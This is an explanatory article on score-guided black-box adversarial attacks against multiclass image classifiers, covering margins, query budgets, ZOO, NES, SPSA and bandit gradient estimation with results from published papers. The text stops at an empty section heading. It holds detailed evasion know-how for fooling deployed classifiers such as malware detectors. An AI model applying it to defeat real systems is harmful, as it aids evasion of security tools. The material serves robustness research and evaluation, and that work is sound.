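# Using class confidence scores to search for adversarial examples against multiclass classifiers

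## Classifiers, class scores and adversarial examples

A multiclass classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to one of a thousand object names, or a file to a family of malware. Many classifiers also return a numerical score for every class, and a small change to the input changes these scores slightly. An attacker can therefore submit slightly altered copies of an input and use the scores to tell which alterations bring the classifier closer to a wrong answer, well before it gives one. This is a score-guided attack, which most papers call a score-based attack.

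NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early adversarial examples to 1988 and to work in 2004 on linear spam filters. Around 2013, two research groups independently found that they could compute misleading inputs by following the gradient of a function of the model's output, meaning the direction in which that function changes fastest. Both groups needed access to the model's internals, whereas score-guided search, which became popular in 2017, uses only the class scores the model returns.

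### From logits to a label

A neural network that sorts inputs into $K$ classes ends by computing $K$ raw numbers, $z_1, \ldots, z_K$, called logits. A larger logit means more support for that class. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and so are hard to read on their own. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \cdots + e^{z_K}}$$

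The exponential in softmax makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. Softmax preserves order, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and that class is the label. For example, logits of 2.74, 1.83, 0.81 and 0 become probabilities of 0.62, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and the label is class 1. Both the logits and the probabilities are score vectors. The attacks do not depend on whether a model that returns 0.62 is right 62% of the time.

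Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so someone who sees only probabilities cannot recover the logits. They can recover the differences between logits, since $z_i - z_j = \ln(p_i / p_j)$, but in practice rounding can make even this impossible. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) points out that softmax output at limited decimal precision barely responds to further rises in the largest logit. Suppose the largest of four logits exceeds each of the others by 12. The top class then has probability 0.99998. If an attacker reduces the gap to 10, the probability falls to 0.99986. An interface that rounds to three decimals returns 1.000 both times, so the attacker cannot see the progress.

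### Adversarial examples and the two budgets

Take an input $x_0$ that the classifier labels correctly as $y$. An adversarial example is an input $x$ close to $x_0$ that receives a different label:

$$\|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) \ne y$$

Here $f(x)$ is the label and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Every pixel value in the altered image must also stay within the permitted range.

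The bars in the formula stand for a distance, and three distances are commonly used. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them for images. The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ, regardless of how much. The L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels change slightly. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to that limit.

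These budgets are easier to grasp as brightness levels. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) allowed an L-infinity change of 0.05 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. On the usual 255-step scale, each colour value can then move by about 13 steps. The paper also reports attacks with an L2 budget of 5. Spread evenly over a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, that budget moves each value by about two and a half steps, though an attacker may concentrate it in a small patch. Carlini and Wagner do not claim that any of the three distances matches what people notice. The distances are conventions, useful mainly because they let researchers hold the attacker to a fixed limit.

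An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns the wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks need more queries. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran one algorithm both ways on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The median number of queries was 944 for an untargeted attack and 7,038 for a targeted attack with a randomly chosen target. Difficulty also depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner reported results for the easiest target, the hardest target and a random one.

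A query is one input sent to the model together with the answer that comes back. Queries take time and often cost money. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues calculated in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) that a million queries to Clarifai's image classifier would cost about 2,400 dollars, based on its price of upwards of 2.40 dollars per thousand. Researchers therefore set a second limit, the query budget, which *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (2020) defines as the maximum number of queries per input before the attack counts as a failure.

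### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full knowledge of the model, called white-box access, can compute gradients exactly and doesn't need to search by trial and error. Few outsiders have this access. NIST justifies assuming it as a way to test a system against the worst case.

With black-box access, the attacker can send queries but knows nothing about how the owner trained the model. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes three levels of detail in the responses. The interface may return the complete score vector, only the top-k scores (those of the $k$ highest-ranked classes), as many commercial services do, or only the label. An attack that receives only the label is called label-only, "decision-based" or "hard-label".

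Ilyas and colleagues measured how these grades affected their attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using random target classes and an L-infinity perturbation limit of 0.05.

| What the interface returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Withholding the other classes' scores raised the median number of queries about fourfold, and withholding the last score raised it by a further factor of more than fifty. These factors compare three algorithms from 2018, so they don't directly measure how useful the scores are. Suya and colleagues later built a stronger attack for the case where only the top score is visible. It clearly beat the 2018 method, but SignFlip, a label-only attack that ignores the score, beat it at most query counts. Since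 an attacker can always ignore a score, seeing it cannot be a disadvantage in principle, so SignFlip's better results mean that the design of attacks for top-k access had fallen behind.

A surrogate is a model that the attacker has full access to and uses as a stand-in for the target. An attacker can have one whatever kind of answer the target returns, or without querying the target at all. The attacker uses exact gradients to compute an adversarial example for the surrogate, then sends it to the target, which it often fools too. The literature calls this transfer. Transfer alone gives no feedback until the final attempt, but a surrogate combined with queries can supply a better starting point or better directions to try.

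A "gray-box" attacker has more than query access but less than full knowledge of the system. NIST's examples are an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, one who knows the parameters but not the training data, and one who has data distributed like the training data or knows which features the system extracts. Researchers use these terms loosely. Suya and colleagues treat similar training data and ready-made surrogates as variations within black-box attacks, as does *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark by Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023). Under NIST's definitions, an attacker who queries a model while holding data like its training set is gray-box. The distinction matters when comparing results because an attack that uses a surrogate to save queries needs other resources instead.

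### The margin and the search loop

A score-guided attacker needs one number that tells how close the current input is to success. The usual choice is the margin. Write $s_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$. For an untargeted attack on an input with original class $y$, the margin is

$$M(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} s_j(x)$$

and for an attack aimed at class $t$ it is

$$M_t(x) = \max_{j \ne t} s_j(x) - s_t(x).$$

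Both are positive at the start and fall below zero once the attacker has succeeded; zero is a tie.

The scores may be logits or probabilities. The margin has the same sign in either case but a different size, which can affect whether an attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner compared the two in white-box attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits, with target classes chosen at random. The attack always succeeded when it minimised the targeted margin in logits, but succeeded on only 44% to 74% of inputs when it used probabilities, depending on how they kept pixel values in range. They found a reason for such failures in related losses built on probabilities. Along the straight path from an original image to an adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve. The curve is nearly flat at the beginning, so the search starts with a tiny gradient.

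Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, reduce the standard score-guided attack to a short loop:

1. Query the original input and record its label and margin.
2. Propose a new input within the perturbation budget.
3. Query the new input and compute its margin.
4. Compare. If the new margin is lower than the best so far, keep the new input; otherwise reject it.
5. Stop if the margin is below zero or the query budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

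The search always measures distance from the original input, not from the latest one, so a series of small steps cannot take it outside the permitted region. Step 2, choosing a proposal, requires the most ingenuity. The attacker may propose a random change, which needs no queries to produce, or may first spend dozens of queries estimating a gradient. The number of rounds can therefore be far smaller than the number of queries.

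### One step with four classes

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" with probability 0.62 and gives "lynx" 0.25, "fox" 0.09 and "dog" 0.04. An attacker tries two small changes to the photograph, A and B.

| Input | Cat | Lynx | Fox | Dog | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.37 | cat |
| Candidate A | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.30 | cat |
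| Candidate B | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.25 | cat |

An attacker who only wants to lower the probability of "cat" prefers candidate A, which reduces it from 0.62 to 0.55. Guo and colleagues use this rule. An attacker who wants to lower the margin prefers candidate B, as Andriushchenko and colleagues would. Candidate B lowers "cat" by less, but it also lowers "fox" and "dog", and all of the lost probability goes to "lynx", the second most likely class. Candidate A shifts probability to two much less likely classes and leaves "lynx" unchanged.

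With only two classes this disagreement could not arise, because the probabilities would sum to one and lowering one would raise the other by the same amount. With more classes, the probability of the original class is an imperfect measure of progress. The label is certain to be unchanged when this probability is above one half, and certain to have changed when it is below $1/K$, here one quarter. In between, the label depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For example, "cat" is no longer the predicted label at 0.49 if "lynx" has 0.51, but it still is at 0.26 if no other class exceeds 0.25. The margin, by contrast, always determines whether the label has changed. That does not make B the better step in every case, since neither the probability nor the margin predicts the result of the next proposal.

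The attacker's goal can reverse the ranking. If the attacker needs the classifier to label the photograph "fox", the targeted margin starts at 0.53. A lowers it to 0.43 and B only to 0.52, so A is clearly better.

The rules an attacker can use also depend on which outputs the attacker sees. An attacker who sees the top two scores can compute the untargeted margin. One who sees only the top score gets 0.55 and 0.58 for the two candidates, learns nothing about "lynx", and can follow only the rule that picks A. A label-only attacker receives "cat" for the starting input and both candidates, so cannot distinguish among the three. For this reason, label-only attacks usually run in the opposite direction. According to Zheng and colleagues, a score-guided search starts at the original input and moves toward another class, while a label-only search starts from an input that already has a wrong label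 and moves toward the original, keeping the label wrong.

### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs whose label the attacker changes within both budgets. In a targeted attack, the new label must be the chosen one. Counting inputs that the classifier already gets wrong would inflate the rate. Carlini and Wagner observe that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker free to choose the easiest wrong label needs no change for the other 20%. Guo and colleagues avoided this by drawing their test images only from those that the model had labelled correctly.

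Papers also report how many queries an attack took, but the average usually covers successful attacks only. An attack that solves the easy inputs quickly and fails on all the others will therefore look very efficient. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared untargeted L2 attacks on Inception v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. SimBA-DCT, a version of Guo and colleagues' attack, averaged 651 queries, while Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many hard images that SimBA-DCT never solved. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352.

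If each failure counts as the full 10,000 queries, the averages per image are roughly 3,970 for SimBA-DCT and 1,730 for Square Attack. This count is a little arbitrary, since some attacks give up before reaching the limit, but it is closer to the number of queries an attacker would use per image when working through a list of images.

Query counts are heavily skewed, with many quick successes and a long tail of slow ones, so Guo and colleagues consider the median more representative than the mean. In L-infinity attacks on the same network, Square Attack averaged 197 queries with a median of 24. A median taken over successes alone still leaves out the failures, so it too should be reported with the success rate.

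Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. *Back in Black* (2021) shows that authors use different criteria for counting an adversarial example. All of them require a wrong label, but only some require the attack to stay within a fixed query budget. These budgets can also differ widely. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05 on Inception v3, Ilyas and colleagues reached 99.2% using targeted attacks with up to a million queries, while Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 99.7% using untargeted attacks with up to 10,000. The half-point difference therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger.

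Papers on defences often report accuracy under attack instead, which is the share of all test inputs that the model still labels correctly. If a model is right on 78% of images and an attacker succeeds on half of those, accuracy under attack is 39%. The best-known way to raise this figure is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and adds them with their correct labels. Accuracy under attack holds only for the attacks that the researchers tried. NIST therefore asks that every evaluation include strong adaptive attacks, which their designers have reworked with knowledge of the defence, because researchers have repeatedly tested defences against weak attackers, only for stronger ones to break them.

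## Estimating the gradient from scores, 2017 to 2018

Before 2017, an attacker who could not compute a model's gradients usually built a surrogate and relied on transfer.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a surrogate for a handwritten-digit classifier that returned only labels. They first trained it on about 100 images labelled by the target. Next they shifted each image in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, queried the target for the labels of the shifted copies, and trained again on the larger set. Each round doubled the set, so six rounds turned 100 digits into 6,400 labelled inputs. They then computed adversarial examples on the surrogate, and the target, hosted by the online service MetaMind, misclassified up to 84.24% of them. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%.

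Those attacks made large changes to pixel values, by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the MetaMind case, and counted any wrong label as a success. Targeted attacks on larger models carried over much less often. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples fooled the service. A few researchers had already searched for adversarial examples by querying the target itself. One group changed a few pixels at a time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and succeeded on 70% of images with an average of 17,000 queries.

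### ZOO: one pixel value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, showed that an attacker who receives scores can do without the surrogate. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means minimising a function by using its values and never its derivatives. Let $L(x)$ be a number that the attacker wants to lower, such as the margin, and let the image $x$ have $d$ pixel values. The gradient $g$ has one entry per pixel value, the rate at which $L$ changes when that value alone changes. ZOO measures an entry by nudging the value up and then down:

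$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is 0.0001. A one-sided difference has an error proportional to $h$, but in the symmetric version the curvature terms cancel and the error shrinks with $h^2$. Because this $h$ is about a fortieth of one brightness step on the 255-step scale, the model must accept fractional pixel values and return scores precise enough to show the change.

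For an untargeted attack, the loss is the margin between the logarithms of the probabilities, cut off at zero once the label changes:

$$L(x) = \max\Big\{\ln p_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} \ln p_j(x),\; 0\Big\}$$

Chen and colleagues introduced the logarithm because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. The logarithm also turns the loss into the margin in logits, the more reliable of the two versions that Carlini and Wagner had compared. The full objective is $\|x - x_0\|_2^2 + c\,L(x)$, where the constant $c$ sets the weight of misclassification relative to distance. ZOO therefore searches for a small perturbation instead of working within a fixed limit on its size.

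A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Two queries for each value make 301,056 queries for a single gradient, which at the Clarifai price given earlier would cost about 720 dollars. An attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO avoids this by updating the image as soon as it has measured a few entries:

1. Pick a pixel value $i$ at random.
2. Make the two queries and compute $\hat g_i$.
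3. Update two running averages for that value: $m_i \leftarrow 0.9\,m_i + 0.1\,\hat g_i$ and $v_i \leftarrow 0.999\,v_i + 0.001\,\hat g_i^2$.
4. Correct both for having started at zero. If this is the $t$-th update of value $i$, set $\hat m_i = m_i/(1 - 0.9^t)$ and $\hat v_i = v_i/(1 - 0.999^t)$.
5. Change the pixel value by $-\eta\,\hat m_i / \sqrt{\hat v_i + 10^{-8}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and return to step 1.

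Steps 3 to 5 are Adam, a standard update rule for training neural networks. The implementation updates 128 pixel values at once, so one iteration uses 256 queries. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which divides the gradient entry by an estimate of the curvature. That estimate needs one more query, at $x$ itself, whose result is reused for every pixel value. Adam was usually faster and found smaller perturbations.

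Even so, an input to Inception v3 has 268,203 values, too many to visit one by one. ZOO's main remedy is to search over a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and enlarge it to full size before adding it to the image. A coarse grid may contain no adversarial example, so for hard images the attack moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 pixels once progress slows. On the finer grids, it also chooses pixels more often from regions where the perturbation is already large.

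On small images, ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner. Its targeted attacks succeeded in 98.9% of attempts on handwritten digits and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, against 100% for the white-box attack on both. The best surrogate attack in the comparison reached 26.74% and 11.48%. But ZOO used far more queries than the surrogate attack. It could run 3,000 iterations on a digit for each of up to nine values of $c$, which allows 6.9 million queries for one image, whereas the surrogate attack used a few thousand labels to train a model that it could use for every image.

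On Inception v3, untargeted ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs within 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, per photograph. Its perturbations had a mean L2 length of 1.20, about three times that of the white-box attack. Chen and colleagues tried one targeted attack on this network and deliberately chose a hard case, in which the network assigned 97.0% probability to "bagel" and 0.0006% to the target class, "grand piano". The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, but it failed when they held the coarse grid fixed.

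### Random directions and natural evolution strategies

Four months later, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, replaced single pixels with random directions that change every pixel at once. They took the estimator from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods that optimise a function by sampling around the current point. Instead of $L(x)$, NES considers the average of $L$ over a small random cloud around $x$:

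$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x + \sigma u)\big]$$

The entries of $u$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the cloud. Moving $x$ moves the cloud, so the gradient of $J$ depends on how the probability density of the sampled points changes with $x$, and the attacker knows this density exactly. Differentiating its logarithm gives $u/\sigma$, and therefore

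$$\nabla J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x + \sigma u)\,u\big].$$

The right-hand side contains only values of $L$, so an attacker can estimate it by averaging over a sample. A plain average would be very noisy, however. For small $\sigma$, each term is roughly $L(x)\,u/\sigma + (g \cdot u)\,u$. The first part carries no information about the gradient and averages to zero, but with $\sigma$ = 0.001 it is a thousand times $L(x)$ in a random direction. Antithetic pairs remove it. For every $u$ the attacker also queries the opposite point, and the subtraction cancels $L(x)$:

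$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i$$

Each fraction is a symmetric finite difference like ZOO's, but taken along $u_i$ instead of along one pixel axis. It approximates $g \cdot u_i$, the slope of $L$ in that direction. The estimate adds up the sampled directions, each weighted by its slope. Since $\mathbb{E}[u u^\top]$ is the identity matrix, the average of $(g \cdot u)\,u$ is $g$.

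The attack then takes a projected step:

$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(x - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)\big)$$

The sign function moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, $\eta$. Clipping changes any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original image, or outside the valid range, to the nearest permitted value. Ilyas and colleagues used $\epsilon$ = 0.05, $\eta$ = 0.01 and 50 queries per estimate. They also used momentum, which blends each new estimate with earlier ones.

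In the 2017 paper, the loss was the negative log-probability of a randomly chosen target class, and each attack could use up to a million queries. Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 99.6% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a mean of 4,910 queries, and on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs against Inception v3 with a mean of 24,780. The ImageNet mean is more than twice the median in the 2018 version, so a minority of hard images accounted for much of the total. For ten images that had to keep the chosen label under rotations of up to 30 degrees, with $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the mean rose to 3.78 million queries. They also adapted the estimator to interfaces that return only the top scores, including Google Cloud Vision.

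They estimated that their attack needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation. They did not run ZOO under the same conditions, because ZOO minimises an L2 distance while their attack works within an L-infinity limit.

### SPSA and a direct comparison

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) compared the methods directly in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Their own attack used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, 1992). At each step it draws random directions whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, computes the paired difference along each one, averages the results, updates the image and projects it back into the permitted region. The original SPSA method divides by the entries of the direction where NES multiplies by them, but this gives the same result when every entry is +1 or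 −1. SPSA is therefore the NES estimator with random signs in place of normal draws. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) found that the choice of distribution hardly matters.

The comparison used 100 ImageNet photographs, an L-infinity limit of two brightness levels out of 255, and ResNet-50, a network with 75% accuracy on unaltered images. Each attack ran for up to 300 steps. The table gives the network's accuracy after each attack.

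| Difference estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Uesato and colleagues ran ZOO without its coarse grid or its uneven sampling of pixels, so these figures understate how well the full attack works, but they isolate the effect of working on one pixel value at a time. With 256 estimates per step, 300 steps make 76,800 updates, about half the number of values in a 224 by 224 image. Many values therefore never change, whereas SPSA and NES change every value at every step. The L-infinity limit prevents the values that ZOO does change from making up for the rest.

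Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to test for defences that make gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. One such defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, which blocks the computation of exact gradients. It had kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet against adversarial examples from a surrogate, but SPSA reduced this to zero. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans up images with a generative model, fell from 75% to 10% on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network, by contrast, kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under an attack with exact gradients. SPSA succeeded where exact gradients had failed on only 0.2% of images. The tests took a lot of computation, with 8,192 estimates per step for up to 100 steps.

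### Why a nearly perpendicular estimate works

The quality of a gradient estimate is easy to calculate if the $q$ random directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is perpendicular to the rest. The estimate is then the projection of $g$ onto the space they span:

$$\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{q} (g \cdot u_i)\,u_i, \qquad \cos^2(\hat g, g) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{q} (g \cdot u_i)^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

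If $q$ were equal to $d$, the directions would form a complete basis and the squared cosine would be 1. No random direction is favoured over another, so each contributes $1/d$ on average, a fact that *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) uses in its proofs. The mean squared cosine is therefore $q/d$, and a typical cosine is

$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{q/d}.$$

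For 100 directions and a 224 by 224 colour image, this is $\sqrt{100/150{,}528}$, or 0.026, so the estimate makes an angle of about 88.5 degrees with the true gradient. NES directions are only approximately perpendicular to one another, but in so many dimensions the result is almost the same.

Even with a cosine of only 0.026, the estimate is much better than a guess because the cosine is positive. The inner product of $\hat g$ with $g$ is a sum of squares, so a small enough step based on the estimate never raises the loss, apart from measurement error, whereas a random step is as likely to raise it as to lower it.

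Progress also accumulates over many steps. Suppose the gradient stays fixed and the attacker takes 100 equal steps, each with fresh directions. The components along the gradient add up to 100 times that of one step, while the remaining components point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, so their sum grows only tenfold. The total movement then has a cosine of about 0.25 with the gradient.

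An L-infinity limit leaves plenty of room for this waste. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the white-box attack changed Inception v3's label with a mean L2 perturbation of 0.37. Moving all 268,203 input values by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 25.9, about seventy times as far. If the loss fell in a straight line, a perturbation of that size would need a cosine of only about 0.014 with the gradient to make the same progress. This is a rough guide, because real losses curve over such distances, but it shows that an attack can succeed even when most of its movement does nothing to lower the loss.

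In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested imperfect gradients. They computed the exact gradient for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values, and gave the rest random signs. A single step of 0.05 in the resulting direction changed the label of more than 60% of the images. That direction is still much better than one NES estimate, since it achieves a fifth of the initial loss reduction that all the correct signs would give.

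### What dimension costs in the worst case

How many queries should this take in general? Suppose the slope of $L$ can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. A step of length $s$ against an estimate with cosine $c$ is then certain to lower the loss by at least $s c\|g\| - \beta s^2/2$. The best choice of $s$ gives

$$\frac{c^2\,\|g\|^2}{2\beta},$$

which is $c^2$ times the guaranteed reduction from the exact gradient. With 100 random directions, $c^2$ is 1/1,505, so 200 queries buy 1/1,505 of a full gradient step. Measuring every pixel value separately buys the whole step for 301,056 queries, which is 1,505 times as many. On this reckoning random directions save nothing.

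In the general theory, too, the number of function values needed grows in proportion to $d$. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation, credits Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny with the first bounds to show this dependence, in 2011. The squared length of an estimate from one random direction is on average $d$ times that of the true gradient, so the steps have to be correspondingly shorter. For convex functions, which have no misleading local minima, *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) shows that a method using two function values per step needs on the order of $d/\tau^2$ steps to come within $\tau$ of the minimum, compared with $1/\tau^2$ for a method using gradients. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better on every such function. Neural network losses are not convex. For smooth nonconvex functions,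 *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2022) gives $d/\tau^2$ as the best known rate, rising to $d/\tau^4$ when the function values are noisy.

NES attacks need far fewer queries than this suggests, partly because the attacker only has to cross into another class, which usually lies close by, rather than find a minimum. Over short distances curvature matters little, so a step of fixed length lowers the loss in proportion to $c$ instead of $c^2$. About 39 steps, each using an estimate from 100 directions, then lower the loss as much as one exact gradient step of the same length. They take 7,800 queries in total and produce a perturbation about six times as long in L2 as the exact step's, which an L-infinity bound usually allows. ZOO tries to keep the L2 distance small, so it has more reason to use extra queries for accuracy.

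The other part of the explanation is that the gradients of image classifiers are more predictable than in the worst case. Worst-case bounds have to allow for a gradient that could point in any direction.

### The bandit method and its priors

Ilyas and colleagues first asked whether anyone could improve on NES without such knowledge. Each pair of queries gives one linear equation, $u_i \cdot g = y_i$, in the gradient $g$, and an attacker has only $k$ equations for $d$ unknowns, too few to determine $g$. The classical method, least squares, takes the shortest vector consistent with the equations, and *Prior Convictions* proves this optimal under its assumptions about noise. It also argues that NES gives almost the same answer, because the two formulas differ only by a correction for overlap between the directions, and random directions barely overlap.

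The theorem offered in support of the equivalence is weaker than it looks, because its bound is much larger than the quantities being compared. For 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized input, the two methods' inner products with $g$ are each about 1/3,000 of $\|g\|^2$, but the theorem only guarantees that they differ by at most 1.25 times $\|g\|^2$. The nearly perpendicular directions are better evidence for the equivalence than this bound.

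Least squares is optimal only for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Ilyas and colleagues identified two things an attacker does know, which they call priors. The time prior is that the gradient changes slowly along the path of an attack. The cosine similarity between gradients at successive NES steps was typically about 0.9, and the gradients were still clearly correlated across steps with an L2 length of 4.0, a typical size for the whole perturbation budget. The tile prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries. Averaging the gradient over square tiles therefore changes its direction little, and tiles of 6 by 6 pixels cut the number of unknowns by a factor of 36. Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether an attacker could concentrate on a few large components, but found little sparsity in any of the three bases they tried.

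Their attack borrows from bandit optimisation, in which a player chooses an action each round and learns only how well that action did. Here the action is a guess $v$ at the gradient, which the attacker keeps from one round to the next. A round of the L2 version uses two queries to improve the guess:

1. Draw a random direction $u$.
2. Query the model at $x + \rho(v + \delta u)$ and $x + \rho(v - \delta u)$, where $\rho$ is a small probe length and $\delta$ sets how far to tilt the guess.
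3. Compute $\Delta = \dfrac{L(x + \rho(v + \delta u)) - L(x + \rho(v - \delta u))}{\delta\rho}\,u$.
4. Update the guess: $v \leftarrow v + \eta\Delta$.
5. Move the image: $x \leftarrow x - h\,v/\|v\|_2$, where $h$ is the image step size, and project it back into the permitted region.

The attack stops when the label changes or the query budget runs out. It implements the time prior by carrying $v$ forward from one step to the next. For the tile prior, $v$ and $u$ hold one number for each colour channel of each tile, and the attacker enlarges them to the full image size before querying.

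If $L$ is nearly linear over the probe length, $v$ cancels in the subtraction in step 3, and $\Delta$ is roughly $2(g \cdot u)\,u$. The guess is then a running sum of two-query gradient estimates. NES with the settings above uses 50 queries per estimate before it moves the image, while the bandit attack moves the image after every two queries and relies on older measurements that are still approximately right. After 500 rounds with a fixed gradient, the guess would have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 with the gradient of a 224 by 224 image. With tiles, its cosine similarity with the tiled gradient would be about 0.35.

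For L-infinity attacks the guess has to stay between −1 and 1, so a different update replaces step 4. It treats $p = (v + 1)/2$ as the probability that an entry of the gradient is positive, and reweights it:

$$p \leftarrow \frac{p\,e^{\eta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\eta\Delta} + (1 - p)\,e^{-\eta\Delta}}, \qquad v = 2p - 1$$

The image then moves by $h$ in every pixel value, against the sign of $v$.

Ilyas and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on Inception v3 using 10,000 ImageNet photographs and allowing up to 10,000 queries per image. The query counts are means over successful attacks.

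| Attack | L-infinity success | Queries | L2 success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 77.8% | 1,735 | 65.6% | 2,938 |
| Bandit, time prior | 88.4% | 1,781 | 69.6% | 2,690 |
| Bandit, time and tile priors | 95.4% | 1,117 | 84.5% | 1,858 |

The time prior alone halved the failures under the L-infinity limit but helped little under L2, where most of the gain came from the tiles. On the images that NES also solved, the full method averaged 703 queries under L-infinity, compared with 1,735 for NES, and 999 under L2, compared with 2,938. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the average over all images falls by roughly half, from about 3,570 to 1,530 under L-infinity and from about 5,370 to 3,120 under L2.

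The bandit method's advantage over NES did not extend to every network. Ilyas and colleagues attacked two other networks with the settings they had tuned on Inception v3. On ResNet-50, the bandit method failed less often than NES under both limits, though under the L2 limit the failure rates were close, at 9.7% and 10.1%. On VGG16, an older network, it failed on 17.2% of images under the L2 limit, compared with 11.6% for NES, and it needed almost as many queries as NES on the images that NES solved (1,219 against 1,244).

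Other work has used the same regularities. *AutoZOOM* (2018) averages over random directions in a reduced space, and *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) models the correlation between neighbouring gradient entries to make the estimates less noisy. *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), which studies optimisers that receive suggested directions, helps explain the savings. In a key error bound, the factor $d$ multiplies only the part of the gradient that lies outside those directions. If the previous gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with the current one, that part holds 19% of the squared length. An attacker has only an estimate of the previous gradient, so the benefit is smaller in practice. An attack can also exploit spatial structure without estimating gradients. According to *Back in Black*, the later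 Square Attack, which tries random square patches, failed less often than the bandit method and used far fewer queries.

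## Random search without a gradient estimate, 2019 to 2020

Every attack from ZOO to the bandit method estimates the gradient from differences between scores and then follows it. A simpler search changes the image, looks at the new scores, and keeps the change if they moved closer to a misclassification. By 2020 researchers had found that this search needs fewer queries than gradient estimation on the usual ImageNet tests, as long as the attacker proposes the right kind of change.

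### Local search and evolution

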